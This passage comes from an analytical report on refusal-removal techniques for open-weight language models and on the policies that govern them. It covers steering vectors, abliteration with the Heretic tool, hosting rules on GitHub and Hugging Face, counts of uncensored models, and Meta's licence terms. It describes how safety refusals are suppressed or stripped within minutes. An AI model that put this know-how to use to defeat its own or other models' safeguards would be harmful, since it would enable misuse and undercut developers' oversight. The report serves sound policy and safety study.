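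The researchers called this "thought suppression" and computed a second vector to counter it. With that vector applied, the 7-billion-parameter model gave reasons why the Tiananmen Square crackdown is a forbidden subject in China, including government censorship. On Taiwan, it first repeated the official position, then described the question as complicated, and under stronger steering called Taiwan an independent nation. The Tiananmen result is good evidence that the model contained information that its usual answers left out. The Taiwan result is harder to interpret, because an answer that keeps changing as the steering gets stronger may partly be a product of the steering.

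In their ethics statement, Cyberey and Evans call the technique "agnostic to the purpose of the censorship and the reason to evade it". It could help a dissident reach forbidden information or a criminal write phishing messages. A company could also use it to make a model refuse more often for children and less often for business customers. The researchers concluded that publication does more good than harm, and they worried that otherwise only companies and governments would have the knowledge.

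One argument for letting a release's purpose decide whether researchers may publish it is that a rule blind to purpose would treat a tool against political censorship exactly like one built to help with fraud. Purpose can also affect what a researcher makes. The second vector targets a behaviour that was about 15 times as common on political prompts as on harmful ones, so it is closer to a single-purpose tool than a general refusal vector is. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* adds some support, as it reports distinct directions for different kinds of refusal. If researchers can isolate the direction for political censorship cleanly, they could publish that direction alone and test that it leaves other refusals in place.

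The argument against judging releases by purpose is that a publisher's purpose does not bind anyone who downloads the file. Isaac and Gervais had a legitimate aim, but when they suppressed one refusal direction, unsafe answers rose from three out of 30 to 14. Purpose is also easy to claim, and people disagree about it. As Cyberey and Evans observe, whether a restriction counts as safety or censorship depends on the observer's values. A Chinese regulator might describe the political refusals as compliance with the law, and a platform that judged releases by purpose would have to take a side.

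A researcher's purpose seems worth considering when judging their conduct, but a poor substitute for measuring what a file does. For example, the hook that suppressed several directions had the same purpose as the single-direction hook and achieved about the same security score, but it did not increase unsafe answers. Researchers could adopt a norm of reporting side effects such as an increase in unsafe answers before publishing a vector, whatever they made it for.

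### Interpretability tools from a large laboratory

Google DeepMind has published a far larger collection of directions without treating them as a hazard. In *Gemma Scope*, Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) released hundreds of sparse autoencoders for Google's Gemma 2 models. A sparse autoencoder is a small separate network that rewrites a model's activations as a mixture of a few directions from a large learned list. Researchers hope each direction will correspond to a recognisable idea.

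In a toy example, an activation consists of two numbers, (4, 4), and the list contains the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). The activation equals both 4 × (1, 0) + 4 × (0, 1) and 4 × (1, 1). The autoencoder's training favours the second description because it uses fewer directions. If (1, 1) is active whenever a text concerns fraud, a researcher can use it to detect that subject. Someone can also use (1, 1) as a steering vector by adding or subtracting multiples of it while the model runs.

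The main release has more than 400 autoencoders, which together contain more than 30 million learned directions, though many of these probably overlap. Training them took over 20 per cent of the computing used to train GPT-3. Lieberum and colleagues shared them because of this expense, so that researchers outside industry could do work they could not otherwise afford. Google DeepMind (2024) hoped the tools would lead to better safeguards against false statements by models and against deception by autonomous AI agents.

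The 2024 paper contains no statement about misuse. It suggests projects such as detecting and fixing jailbreaks (ways of getting around a model's safety training), finding new jailbreaks to test models, and comparing the autoencoders' directions with ordinary steering vectors. The researchers knew about refusal directions, because one of them, Neel Nanda, supervised the 2024 refusal project.

Gemma Scope's successor, Gemma Scope 2, came out in December 2025 and covers every size of Gemma 3, up to 27 billion parameters. Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2* (2025) presents tools made specifically for the chat versions and lists refusal mechanisms among the things researchers can study with them. A forum post by the same team, *Announcing Gemma Scope 2*, recommends particular autoencoders for steering a model and doesn't discuss misuse.

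The researchers don't explain this silence, but a plausible reason is that someone who only wants to remove refusals doesn't need a collection this large. Finding a single refusal direction takes far less computation than training an autoencoder, and the method was already public. Isaac and Gervais also cite 2024 research in which steering refusal through autoencoders reduced models' general abilities. The collection therefore probably added little risk of refusal removal. If the researchers had said so, readers would know they had considered the question.

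Google's licensing choice is also relevant to Young's. The autoencoders have a permissive Creative Commons licence, while Gemma 2 has Google's own custom terms. This shows a developer licensing files about a model's internal signals separately from the model. But Google owns both and can license them as it likes, so its choice doesn't settle whether an outsider may publish directions computed from a restricted model.

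### What withholding the weights achieves

The four projects compare as follows.

| Work | What it published | What it withheld | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Young, 2025 | Directions, configurations, results and some modified checkpoints | Checkpoints of models with restrictive licences, except to verified researchers | Licence terms |
| Isaac and Gervais, 2026 | Code, cleaned-up data, results and redacted outputs | Modified checkpoints, trained adapters, attack material and raw unsafe answers | Dual use |
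| Cyberey and Evans, 2025 | Code for computing and applying vectors | No checkpoint to withhold, because the method works at run time | None needed; they argue for open publication |
| Lieberum and colleagues, 2024 | Autoencoder weights and a tutorial | No modified model reported | None; the paper does not discuss misuse |

Once a direction is public, withholding the matching modified checkpoint does almost nothing to stop a capable user from recreating it. Llama 3.1 8B, one of the models Young tested, has about 8 billion weights, so a modified checkpoint takes up about 16 gigabytes. A direction for that model is a list of 4,096 numbers, which takes up only a few kilobytes. The user can easily get the original weights, which Meta distributes. They still have to apply the direction properly, but published code and settings remove much of the difficulty.

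Withholding modified weights hinders people who cannot program more than those who can, but only until someone else uploads a modified version of the model. For popular models, someone usually already has, as Young points out, so releasing another checkpoint probably changes very little.

A researcher may also withhold a checkpoint to avoid redistributing another company's model in altered form, which was apparently Young's concern, or to avoid personally supplying a finished product, even when others already do. Both reasons apply even if withholding doesn't reduce the number of modified models in circulation. None of the four papers measured whether its choices reduced that number.

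Restraint could matter more for models that existing tools can't modify. One of Young's 16 models has an unusual internal design, and only one of the four tools, Heretic, could modify it. If no public tool works on a new model, publishing a direction with code gives others most of a working method. A researcher who wanted to delay removal would have to withhold the direction and code as well as the weights, much as BadLlama withheld its training data and exact methods in 2023.

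## Heretic and the rules of the sites that host it

The researchers who withheld modified weights each made that decision for a few models, but the publisher of a removal tool leaves its users to decide whether to release the weights they modify. Heretic, a free program that Philipp Emanuel Weidmann released in 2025, is one of the best-known removal tools. GitHub hosts its code, and Hugging Face hosts many of the models people have made with it, so the two companies' rules affect how easily people can find the code and the models.

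### What Heretic automates

People who applied the 2024 method by hand tried different settings and judged the results informally, because a weak change left many refusals in place and a strong one could damage the model's other abilities. Heretic automates this search. According to *Heretic and the new reality of modifiable AI safety*, a blog post for security managers, it looks for settings that leave few refusals while keeping the model's behaviour on harmless requests close to the original's. The user supplies an open-weight model and gets a modified checkpoint.

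The two aims still conflict. Heretic's documentation warns that results vary with the user's hardware and software, and that benchmark scores are no substitute for human evaluation. Young's mixed results with Heretic support the warning.

Heretic's main advantage is convenience. WXXI News' *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*, a 2026 report from the US radio network NPR, describes a process that takes two lines of instructions and can finish in a few minutes. Noam Schwartz, chief executive of the AI security company Alice, told NPR that this used to require a senior data scientist but that anyone with a $400 laptop can now do it, though this is presumably true only of models small enough for such a laptop.

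Weidmann released Heretic under the AGPL, a licence that lets anyone copy, change and share the program if they pass on the source code under the same terms. Other sites therefore don't need his permission under copyright law to host copies. GitHub could make Heretic harder to find by removing it, but could not remove copies hosted elsewhere.

### The Financial Times test

In May 2026 the Financial Times reported tests that it had run with Alice. According to *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes*, the Irish Times' reprint of the story, the Financial Times used Heretic to remove the safeguards from Meta's Llama 3.3 in less than ten minutes without specialist hardware. The modified model then answered questions about subjects that the original had refused to discuss. A modified version of Google's Gemma 3 also responded to requests about a chemical attack, card theft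 and child abuse. The story doesn't say whether Heretic produced that version.

The test was only a demonstration. The newspaper did not report the number of prompts or the rate of compliance, compare the answers with web search results, or say whether an expert had checked the answers for accuracy. The speed is also hard to interpret. Heretic took about 45 minutes in Young's tests, so the newspaper may have used a faster computer, a shorter search or a later version of the program. Alice sells protection against this kind of misuse, and it had not notified Meta, Google or GitHub before it shared its findings.

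These gaps matter less for the claim that removal has become easy, because a single success by journalists is direct evidence of that. Kawin Ethayarajh, who researches applied AI at the University of Chicago, told the newspaper that removal once took a more informed and persistent person and is now much easier for the average person. The journalists worked with a security company, so they were not quite average, but they were much closer to average than the researchers who developed the method.

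Weidmann told the Financial Times that he had removed the safeguards from Google's Gemma 4 within 90 minutes of its release. If he is right, the period in which a new model is available only with its refusals intact can be less than two hours. For Llama 3 70B in 2024, it was 20 days. The "already possible" defence is weakest during this period, and an automated tool can shorten it for every model the tool supports.

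### GitHub's rule and the Exchange dispute

GitHub responded to the newspaper by citing a rule about hacking. It said it prohibits content that directly supports unlawful attacks or malware campaigns but allows source code that people could use to develop malware, because such code has "educational value" and benefits the security community overall.

GitHub's published policy matches this statement and is more detailed. It forbids using the site in direct support of unlawful attacks that cause "technical harms", which it defines as overconsumption of resources, physical damage, downtime, denial of service or data loss. GitHub allows dual-use content and assumes that the people who post it mean well. If abuse becomes very widespread, GitHub may restrict a particular copy, usually by making visitors log in to see it, and the owner can appeal. GitHub makes these restrictions temporary where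 feasible and does not use them to permanently remove a type of content from the site.

GitHub wrote this rule after a dispute over Microsoft Exchange, a widely used email server. In March 2021 a security researcher uploaded code demonstrating an attack on a set of Exchange flaws known as ProxyLogon. Microsoft, which owns GitHub, had said that Chinese state-sponsored hackers were using the flaws to break into servers around the world. GitHub took the code down, saying that attackers were actively exploiting a recently disclosed vulnerability. Widespread criticism of the removal led directly to GitHub changing its policy, according to The Hacker News' *GitHub Updates Policy to Remove Exploit* (2021).

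GitHub adopted the new rule in June, after a month of public comment. GitHub's *Updates to our policies regarding exploits, malware, and vulnerability research* (2021) acknowledged that people could have read the earlier wording as hostile to dual-use projects, and made clear that such projects were welcome. The grounds for removal also narrowed. In March, GitHub had needed only that criminals somewhere were exploiting the flaw. Under the June rule, it acts when an attack uses GitHub itself, for instance to deliver malicious code.

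Alice found a user of a cybercrime forum recommending Heretic to someone who wanted AI help with scam calls. GitHub might have counted that against Heretic under its March 2021 reasoning, but it hardly matters under the current rule, because Heretic changes a file on the user's own computer and any later crime happens elsewhere. The emergency power to restrict a project during an attack would probably never apply either.

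A rule for attack code may not suit a removal tool. Publishing an exploit helps defenders because the software's maker can release a fix, and the exploit then stops working on updated machines. Open-weight developers have no such fix. Heretic does help researchers see what a model can do without its refusals, and developers can use it to test their next model. But much of the educational value was already available in the code that Arditi and colleagues published in 2024, and Heretic mainly made the method easier to use.

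### Judging a project by its purpose

GitHub has a second rule that is closer to the subject. In April 2024 it proposed to ban projects designed for, or promoting, the use of synthetic media to make intimate images of people without their consent or to spread disinformation. In *A policy proposal on our approach to deepfake tools and responsible AI* (2024), GitHub said it wanted to follow the approach of its malware policy, which tolerates dual-use research and bans actively harmful projects. However, a malware project breaches the older rule when it supports an actual attack, whereas an image tool can breach the newer one before anyone has used it, because of what its makers built or promoted it for.

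During the public consultation, one person asked whether the ban would affect uncensored models and techniques for uncensoring them. Someone evidently on GitHub's staff replied in *Add Policy on Synthetic and Manipulated Media Tools* that the ban generally would not prohibit such models, or code and documentation for making them, when they were shared for research. It would prohibit projects specifically for making the banned material. This is GitHub's most direct statement on refusal removal, and it came in the same spring as the forum post by Arditi's group, more than a year before Heretic.

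In an early example of enforcement from the same discussion, the developer of a face-swapping program wrote that GitHub was going to remove his project within three days. GitHub replied that it hoped he would keep the program public with a few modifications, and that it expected projects not to link to sites that distribute non-consensual intimate images. The developer took this as an instruction to delete some links, and complained that nothing guaranteed the project would survive a later policy. The code could stay, and people could still misuse it as before.

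In autumn 2025 GitHub proposed extending the rule to child sexual abuse material and terrorist content. The version now in force names large language models and bans any project that is designed for, encourages or suggests using them to make sexual material involving minors, violent extremist propaganda or non-consensual sexual imagery. To decide whether a project breaks the rule, GitHub examines its configuration, marketing, documentation and outside links, and the support its maintainers give users. The current rule omits disinformation, which the 2024 proposal covered, but GitHub separately prohibits deceptive content that is likely to harm the public interest.

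Heretic probably complies with this rule. Weidmann advertises it as "fully automatic censorship removal", a general purpose that the rule does not ban. Models modified with it may well produce banned material, but GitHub told users in 2024 that the rule did not affect general image generators, some of which also produce such material. An identical copy of Heretic would presumably breach the rule if it came with instructions for making extremist propaganda.

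A careful publisher can therefore easily satisfy a rule about purpose. Hosts can still use the rule to remove projects that advertise abuse and help newcomers commit it, and GitHub argued in 2024 that this would significantly limit the supply of harmful tools to a mass audience. The rule doesn't cover a tool with neutral documentation, whatever its users intend to do with it.

### Hugging Face and modified checkpoints

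Hugging Face mainly hosts models and data, so it has to make decisions about models whose refusals have been removed more often than about the programs that remove them. When it revised its content policy in June 2023, the company named consent as a core value. In *Announcing our new Community Policy* (2023), it applied this value to what users see and to how the site's content represents people, and promised to intervene in disputes between users and uploaders only when necessary.

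The policy prohibits several kinds of content that a modified model might produce, including sexual content involving minors, terrorist content and sexual content made without consent, according to *Restricted Content Categories Including Minor Safety and Privacy* from ConductAtlas, a service that tracks companies' terms. ConductAtlas' *Prohibited Content Categories Including ML-Specific Restrictions* also quotes a ban on content that "attempts to transmit or generate malicious code". None of these categories explicitly includes refusal removal. A checkpoint that will write malware on request could arguably fall under the last one, but so could many ordinary models that write malware when someone phrases the request cleverly. The clause makes more sense as a ban on models built to transmit or generate malicious code.

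ConductAtlas' *Hugging Face Content Policy*, a copy of the rules from August 2026, includes a duty to take "appropriate steps" before uploading to minimise the risk that content could be used to generate child exploitation or pro-terror material. Removing a model's refusals seems to increase that risk, but the duty may bind only users in Australia, and "appropriate" is open to interpretation. Hugging Face also reserves the right to moderate other types of content as the technology changes, so it could act against modified checkpoints without rewriting its policy.

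Anyone can report a repository, the page that holds a model and its files, on Hugging Face. According to the company's *Moderation* page, the report opens a public discussion where the uploader can respond. The company can then reduce the model's visibility, ask its owner to restrict or hide it, or disable access to it, according to its *Ethics and Society Newsletter #3*. A "Not For All Audiences" label warns visitors about sensitive content.

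Most modified models stay online without even the label. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025), a study of uncensored models in cybercrime, found 11,598 such models on Hugging Face, of which the site had flagged 1,916, or 16.5 per cent. The study interprets the label as a finding that the model violated the content policy. If that is correct, Hugging Face left models available after deciding that they broke its rules.

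Enforcement has also been patchy where the policy is more specific. In 2025, 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* traced image models that users had re-uploaded from Civitai, another model-sharing site. Hugging Face bans sexual content made without consent, but a model of a real person's face produces such content only when a user asks for it. A language model without refusals presents the same difficulty, since the file itself is not forbidden content and its output depends on the user's requests. eSafety's *Hugging Face*, a guide from Australia's online safety regulator, notes that the company says it removes models that breach its policies, but that people have reported uploads capable of making non-consensual material.

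GitHub has said that it accepts code for uncensoring models in good-faith research. Hugging Face has the power to remove modified checkpoints but mostly leaves them up. In April 2026 the counter-terrorism research centre NCITE demonstrated abliterated models to members of the US House of Representatives. One of them, Andy Ogles, afterwards described such software as readily available on "kind of the black market", but WYSU (2026) pointed out in its version of the NPR report that neither GitHub nor Hugging Face is a black market.

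Both sites handle copyright complaints through a separate process, with formal notices that the uploader can contest. A developer can also approach a project directly, as Meta did when it sent Heretic a legal notice.

### Why the counts differ

Estimates of the number of modified models range from about 3,500 to more than 12,000. Weidmann told the Financial Times that people had made over 3,500 models with Heretic and downloaded them 13 million times. NPR reported that Hugging Face listed more than 6,000 abliterated models, compared with about 600 in 2024. NPR attributes to NCITE only the finding that abliterated models now outnumber those modified by other methods, though news reports sometimes credit NCITE with the larger number as well.

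Two academic counts cover more methods. Bahrad Sokhansanj's *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (2025) examined 8,608 repositories of models with altered safety behaviour. *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) searched Hugging Face in English, Chinese and Japanese, followed 15 prolific uploaders, and gathered 17,727 candidates. An AI model then sorted the candidates and kept 12,360 repositories connected with removing safeguards.

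| Source | What it counted | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Weidmann, in The Irish Times | Models made with Heretic | Over 3,500 |
| WXXI News | Models listed as abliterated | Over 6,000 |
| *Uncensored AI in the Wild* | Repositories of safety-modified models | 8,608 |
| *Consiglieres in the Shadow* | Uncensored models, among over 700,000 | 11,598 |
| *Uncensored Open-weight Models* | Repositories connected with removing safeguards | 12,360 |
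| *Uncensored Open-weight Models* | Original uncensored models among these | 3,471 |

The totals differ partly because they cover different sets of models. Heretic is one tool for abliteration, and abliteration is one way to remove refusals. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* uses an even wider definition, so its total includes models that never had refusal training, such as GPT-J from 2021.

Copies affect the number of repositories even more. Suppose one person removes a model's refusals and uploads the result. A second person compresses it into three smaller versions for different computers and gives each its own repository, and a third blends it with another model and uploads the blend. Hugging Face then has five repositories, but only one person has removed refusals. Original models make up 28 per cent of the 12,360 repositories in *Uncensored Open-weight Models*. Most of the rest are compressed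 copies, blends and datasets.

This also makes it less likely that Weidmann's figure counts only separate modifications. He claimed over 3,500 Heretic models in May 2026, but the study published that September found 3,471 originals across all methods. Both numbers can be right if his includes copies, or if the study missed or misclassified some models. He presumably relied on the labels that uploaders attach to their models, since Heretic runs on other people's computers.

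Download counts are even harder to interpret. Weidmann's figures work out to an average of about 3,700 per model. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* reports an average of 15,461, or about 179 million in total, but the ten most popular models had more than 2.5 million each and so account for more than 25 million of these. Automated systems may also download the same file repeatedly, and one person may try several models.

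### What the counts miss

These figures are all based on uploads. A person who runs Heretic at home and keeps the result private creates no repository and adds nothing to any total, except perhaps a download of the original model. Public counts overstate the number of distinct modifications and also leave out private ones.

The error in the public numbers may grow as removal gets easier. When removal took expertise, most people who wanted a modified model had to download one someone else had made. Once they can make their own in a few minutes, some will stop downloading, and the public numbers could level off or fall while use continues to rise. The same would happen if Hugging Face began deleting modified checkpoints but GitHub kept hosting the tools.

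Software projects are another indirect sign of use. *Uncensored Open-weight Models* found 1,643 projects on GitHub that include, recommend or default to an uncensored model. Otherwise the evidence about users is mostly anecdotal. NPR found accounts on X whose owners said they had made pornography with abliterated models. It also cites a report from the Counter Extremism Project, a non-profit group, about a member of a pro-ISIS chat room who claimed to have used an uncensored AI to research explosives. These cases show that some people with bad intentions are interested, but not how many there are or how much the models helped them.

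### How often modified models comply

Laboratory tests can measure how the models respond to requests, but not how people use them. Sokhansanj tested 20 representative modified models with requests on subjects such as election disinformation and crime. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* reports that unmodified models complied with an average of 19.2 per cent of unsafe requests, while the modified ones complied far more often.

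In July 2026, Tech Against Terrorism, an organisation that works against terrorist use of the internet, published a pilot benchmark that graded nearly 2,500 answers from 27 models, 23 of them open-weight. Two of these were versions that outsiders had modified and anyone could download. One complied with 89 per cent of the requests and the other with 100 per cent. Across all 27 models, 57 per cent of answers were full refusals.

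The pilot tested only two models and covered only 26 of the 152 types of misuse the organisation had identified. Each model got one attempt at each prompt, with no follow-up. The organisation graded usefulness separately from compliance and judged that about a third of all answers offered real help beyond what an ordinary search would provide.

In the pilot, giving research as the reason for a request, instead of an openly harmful purpose, raised compliance from 17 to 42 per cent without changing the technical content. Someone willing to lie can therefore get a good deal of help from models that still have their refusals, which makes the contrast with modified models less sharp. Removing refusals makes compliance much more reliable and means users do not need to find the right excuse.

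### Weidmann's case and its critics

Weidmann defends Heretic chiefly as a response to concentrated power. He told NPR that a "very small set of entities" decides what is acceptable for AI models to say, and that this creates a stifling intellectual climate. He also argued that if only the powerful have unrestricted models, the present distribution of power will become permanent. The argument is plausible when applied to developers, since a company that trains a model can always use it without the refusals it adds for the public.

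Heretic addresses that imbalance only in part. According to NPR, Weidmann was referring to the large companies that make proprietary models, and Heretic cannot modify their models because the weights are not public. Removing refusals from open models still leaves the most capable models under their owners' control. His best answer is that users did not choose the restrictions on open-weight models either. The Chinese models that Cyberey and Evans studied, which avoided questions about Tiananmen Square, are a strong example. But a user who wants to remove only the political refusals from such a model may, with a general tool, also remove the ones about weapons.

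The counter-terrorism objection concerns the people who gain from wider access. Weidmann compares AI to a search engine and regards criminal use as a consequence of models being tools. Samuel Hunter, a senior scientist at NCITE, is more worried that models can encourage a user, which a search engine does not do. He described abliterated models that respond to a bomb plan with cheerful enthusiasm, and he fears the effect on someone who has no other social contact.

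Weidmann's defenders can reply that ordinary chatbots have the same fault. NPR notes that people have used models with safeguards to plan mass violence, and that parents have accused chatbots of encouraging their children to harm themselves. This weakens the claim that the danger is specific to modified models. But a company that runs a chatbot can detect such conversations, close the account and correct the model afterwards, and nobody can do that for a model on a private computer.

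Safety researchers object mainly that Heretic lets people remove safety training without technical skill. The counterargument, as with the 2024 method, is that people without that skill could already download modified checkpoints of popular models. Heretic makes more difference for obscure or newly released models, and for people who don't want a record of having downloaded a model labelled as uncensored.

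Both sides accept that models without refusals have legitimate uses. Schwartz mentions cybersecurity research and catching criminals, and Hunter says that police could use them to simulate terrorist attacks. One compromise would be to reserve such models for verified professionals, much as Young did with some of his checkpoints. But that would create the arrangement Weidmann objects to, in which institutions have unrestricted models and the public does not. He is already working to keep Heretic usable if platforms start removing abliterated models.

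## Meta's legal notice to the Heretic project

In May 2026, a firm acting for Meta sent the Heretic project a legal notice about models derived from Llama, Meta's family of open-weight models. The project deleted the Llama models it had published but kept its removal tool online, so anyone with an original Llama model could still recreate the deleted ones. The legal grounds of the notice never became fully public. Meta's licence suggests what they might have been, and shows why a licence covers a modified model more easily than the tool that made it.

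### What is known about the notice

Most available information comes from the project's own announcement, which several technology sites summarised. According to AI-RADAR's *Meta's Legal Notice and Heretic's Response*, the notice arrived by email, and the project removed Llama derivatives from every repository under its control. Techyon's *Heretic has been served a legal notice by Meta, Inc* identifies the sender as a services provider representing Meta. Neither account mentions a demand about the program or about Llama models that other people had made with it.

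The project described its compliance as "recanting", and much of the announcement was sarcastic. It noted that Llama trailed 168 models from 23 competitors on LM Arena, a public leaderboard, and that Meta faced lawsuits and investigations over how it had created Llama. Tech Jacks Solutions describes one such case, in which three authors sued Meta in 2023, alleging that it had trained Llama on pirated books. The announcement ended with a promise to help keep AI "controlled by those who have always known what is best for humanity". Techyon reported this promise as sincere, which is a reason for some caution about its account.

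AI Productivity's *Meta Sends Legal Notice to Heretic, an Open-Source LLM Project* says that the specific legal claims have not been fully disclosed, and guesses that they concern the Llama licence. The guess is reasonable, but several complaints would fit. Meta may have objected that the models lacked the labels its licence requires, that they misused the Llama name, that removing refusals broke its rules on acceptable use, or that the project was infringing copyright. The project could have answered a complaint about labels by adding them, but one about refusals would apply to every Llama model that anyone makes with Heretic.

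The project's compliance doesn't show which complaint Meta made or whether Meta would have won in court. A volunteer project has good reason to delete a few files rather than fight a company of Meta's size, especially when its users can recreate them. Meta appears to have said nothing in public about the notice. It also declined to comment when the Financial Times asked about removal tools that month, according to Futurism's *New Tools Strip AI Guardrails In Minutes*.

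The same announcement introduced a second copy of Heretic's code on Codeberg, a hosting site in Germany. In a separate discussion on GitHub, the Heretic Project said, without naming Meta, that it was "under attack" from authoritarian attitudes to AI. It asked for ideas to make its code and models harder to suppress. It had reason to worry about the models because nearly all of them were on Hugging Face.

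The notice doesn't seem to have slowed the spread of Heretic models overall. Weidmann put their downloads at 13 million in May, and heise's *Heretic-Entwickler Philipp Emanuel Weidmann ist tot* later reported his figure of more than 100 million on Hugging Face alone. Both numbers are his own, and they don't show how many of the models came from Llama. In late November, two days before his death, he archived the project and left its development to other programmers. Newsbomb's *«Η μάχη για την ελευθερία της σκέψης»*, a Greek news report, says that nobody had confirmed any link between his death and his work.

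### What Meta's licence forbids

The Financial Times modified Llama 3.3, which Meta distributes under the *Llama 3.3 Community License Agreement* (2024). The agreement lets people use, copy, modify and distribute the model and create derivative works free of charge, though companies with more than 700 million monthly users need separate permission. Anyone who distributes the model or a derivative must include a copy of the agreement, display the words "Built with Llama", and begin the name of any model they made from it with "Llama". A person who follows the naming rule when publishing a model without refusals therefore puts Meta's brand at the front of its name, which is awkward for Meta.

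The licence also incorporates an acceptable use policy, which narrows these permissions. The full policy appears on the model's download page, Meta's *Llama 3.3 70B Instruct*. Most of it concerns harmful uses such as fraud, terrorism and malware. In one clause, users agree not to use Llama 3.3, or let others use it, to deliberately bypass or strip out safety measures or limits on use, or to "facilitate" such an attempt. The same clause rules out switching on any "functionality disabled by Meta".

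Meta's *Llama 3 Acceptable Use Policy*, for the models it released in April 2024, does not contain this clause, so the person who uploaded the first "abliterated" Llama 3 that May did not breach it. Meta had added the clause by Llama 3.2, whose *Use Policy* includes it, and the *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy* repeats it. The timing is consistent with a reaction to the new removal method, but Meta may have added the clause as part of a routine update to its terms.

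The clause seems to ban removing Llama's refusals, but its wording is ambiguous. The ban begins with the words "use Llama 3.3 to" and falls under a heading about violating the law or other people's rights. On a narrow reading, Meta forbids people to use Llama as a tool for breaking safeguards, for instance by having it write prompts that defeat another model's refusals. A wider reading also treats changing Llama's own weights as a use of Llama. The wider reading seems better because "functionality disabled by Meta" most naturally describes things that Llama itself could otherwise do. A defendant could still argue for the narrow reading, and no court is known to have decided between them.

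The policy also forbids using Llama to interact with outside software "designed to generate unlawful content or engage in unlawful or harmful conduct". Heretic fits that description poorly. It mainly changes a model's weights, although users can also chat with the modified model to test it, and its documentation describes a general purpose. Meta would have to show that Heretic's design was harmful, which is much harder than showing that the program removes a safety measure.

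These terms matter more once refusals are gone. *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (2024) explains that developers train models partly to enforce their own usage rules, citing OpenAI's statement that it trained GPT-4 to refuse certain requests that violate its policies. Refusals stop some prohibited uses before they happen, while the written policy can only give Meta grounds to act after it discovers a violation.

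If someone breaches the agreement, Meta may end it, and the person must then delete the Llama materials and stop using them. The person must also protect Meta against third-party claims arising from their use or distribution of the model, so someone who publishes a modified Llama could in principle have to cover Meta's costs if a victim of misuse sues the company. Meta would have to enforce this against people who may be anonymous or live abroad. The agreement gives California's courts exclusive jurisdiction, but Weidmann lived in India.

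### Whom the licence binds

A licence is an agreement, so it doesn't automatically apply to everyone whose work affects the model. People accept Meta's terms by clicking a button, or by using or distributing any part of the Llama materials. This covers someone who removes the refusals from their own copy of Llama, and probably someone who downloads the result and runs it. A court might ask whether the second person had reasonable notice of the terms, particularly if the uploader left them out.

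A programmer who has never downloaded Llama has not accepted its licence, so Meta's ban on facilitating removal would not bind her. This would be true even if she wrote a removal tool that worked on Llama, provided she had tested it only on models with permissive licences. Meta would need some other legal ground to object, such as a statute or copyright in something she copied.

The Heretic project was in a different position because it had published Llama derivatives. Whoever published them had accepted the terms by using and distributing Llama materials. Meta could argue that this person was also "facilitating" removal by publishing Heretic, even though the program contains no part of Llama, but there is no public sign that Meta did so. The wording plausibly supports this argument, but it would make a programmer's freedom to publish the same code depend on whether he had ever downloaded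 Llama.

The argument would also weaken after the agreement ended. Under the licence, only the sections on warranties, liability and governing law survive termination, and none of them includes the acceptable use policy. Meta might still have a claim over an earlier breach, but a former user who deletes every copy of Llama may be freer to publish a removal tool than a current user.

### What counts as a derivative

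Whether a file is subject to the original model's terms depends on whether it counts as a "derivative" of that model. Meta's Llama licence uses "derivative works" and "modifications" without defining either. Outside the licence, Meta describes fine-tuned versions of Llama as derivative models that must comply with the licence and policy. This guidance shows how Meta reads its own terms, but it wouldn't settle how a court should treat an adapter.

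Google's custom terms for the Gemma models up to Gemma 3 define a "model derivative" more fully. The definition covers modifications of Gemma, works based on Gemma, and other machine-learning models made to perform like Gemma by transferring patterns from its weights, operations or outputs. This last group includes distilled models, which may contain none of Gemma's original weights. Anyone who distributes a derivative must pass on Google's use restrictions, which forbid attempts to override or circumvent "safety filters". That phrase fits separate filtering software better than refusals trained into a model.

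RAIL (Responsible AI Licence) licences give broad permission to share a model but forbid certain uses. The CreativeML OpenRAIL-M licence of 2022, best known from the image generator Stable Diffusion, defines derivatives almost as Google does, but also covers the transfer of activations into another model. It classes the accompanying code used to define, run or test the model separately, as "complementary material". The use restrictions apply to the model and its derivatives but not to this code.

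An outsider's removal tool isn't complementary material either, since it didn't come with the model. The category still helps to show what the restrictions are for, because the licence's drafters could have extended them to software but chose not to. The list of forbidden uses covers harmful things people might do with the model, such as breaking the law or exploiting children, and doesn't include removing safeguards.

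The MIT and Apache 2.0 licences place no limits on use. MIT requires people who share copies to keep the copyright notice. Apache also requires them to include the licence and mark the files they changed. Apache's definition of a derivative excludes works that remain separable from the original, a description that fits an adapter quite well. Whether an adapter counts as a derivative matters little in practice, because both licences allow people to share derivatives.

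### One change, four ways to share it

Suppose a programmer downloads a model, accepts its terms and removes its refusals. The programmer can then release a modified checkpoint, an adapter, a steering vector or the tool used to remove the refusals. The table shows how each licence treats these four options. "Clear text" means that the wording settles the question, and "arguable" means that it supports more than one answer. "Untested in court" means that a claim extends the wording to something that contains no part of the model, and only a court ruling could settle whether that extension is valid.

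| What he shares | Llama 3.3 | Gemma, up to Gemma 3 | CreativeML OpenRAIL-M | MIT or Apache 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modified checkpoint | A derivative: clear text. Forbidden: arguable, probably yes | A derivative: clear text. Forbidden: arguable | A derivative, which he may share with the use restrictions: clear text | Allowed with the required notices: clear text |
| Adapter | A derivative: arguable. Forbidden: arguable | A derivative: arguable, probably yes. Forbidden: arguable | A derivative: arguable. No ban on removing refusals: clear text | Allowed: clear text |
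| Steering vector | A derivative: arguable, less likely. Forbidden: arguable | A derivative: arguable, less likely. No ban on removing refusals: clear text | Allowed: clear text |
| Removal tool | Not a derivative: clear text. Forbidden to someone who accepted the terms: untested in court | Not a derivative: clear text. Forbidden to someone who accepted the terms: untested in court | Not a derivative, and no ban on removing refusals: clear text | Allowed: clear text |

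The checkpoint is the easiest case because it is a modified copy of the whole model. Llama's labeling and naming conditions apply to it, as do Google's conditions on passing along use restrictions. The clauses about safeguards determine whether the programmer may share it at all. Meta's clause, which refers to disabled functionality, gives stronger grounds for objecting than Google's, which refers to filters.

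An adapter file may contain none of the original model's weights, so it isn't a derivative if that means a copy with changes. That position is harder to defend under Google's wording, because an adapter that fits only Gemma and only alters Gemma is naturally described as a modification of Gemma or a work based on it. Meta's undefined terms leave more room for argument.

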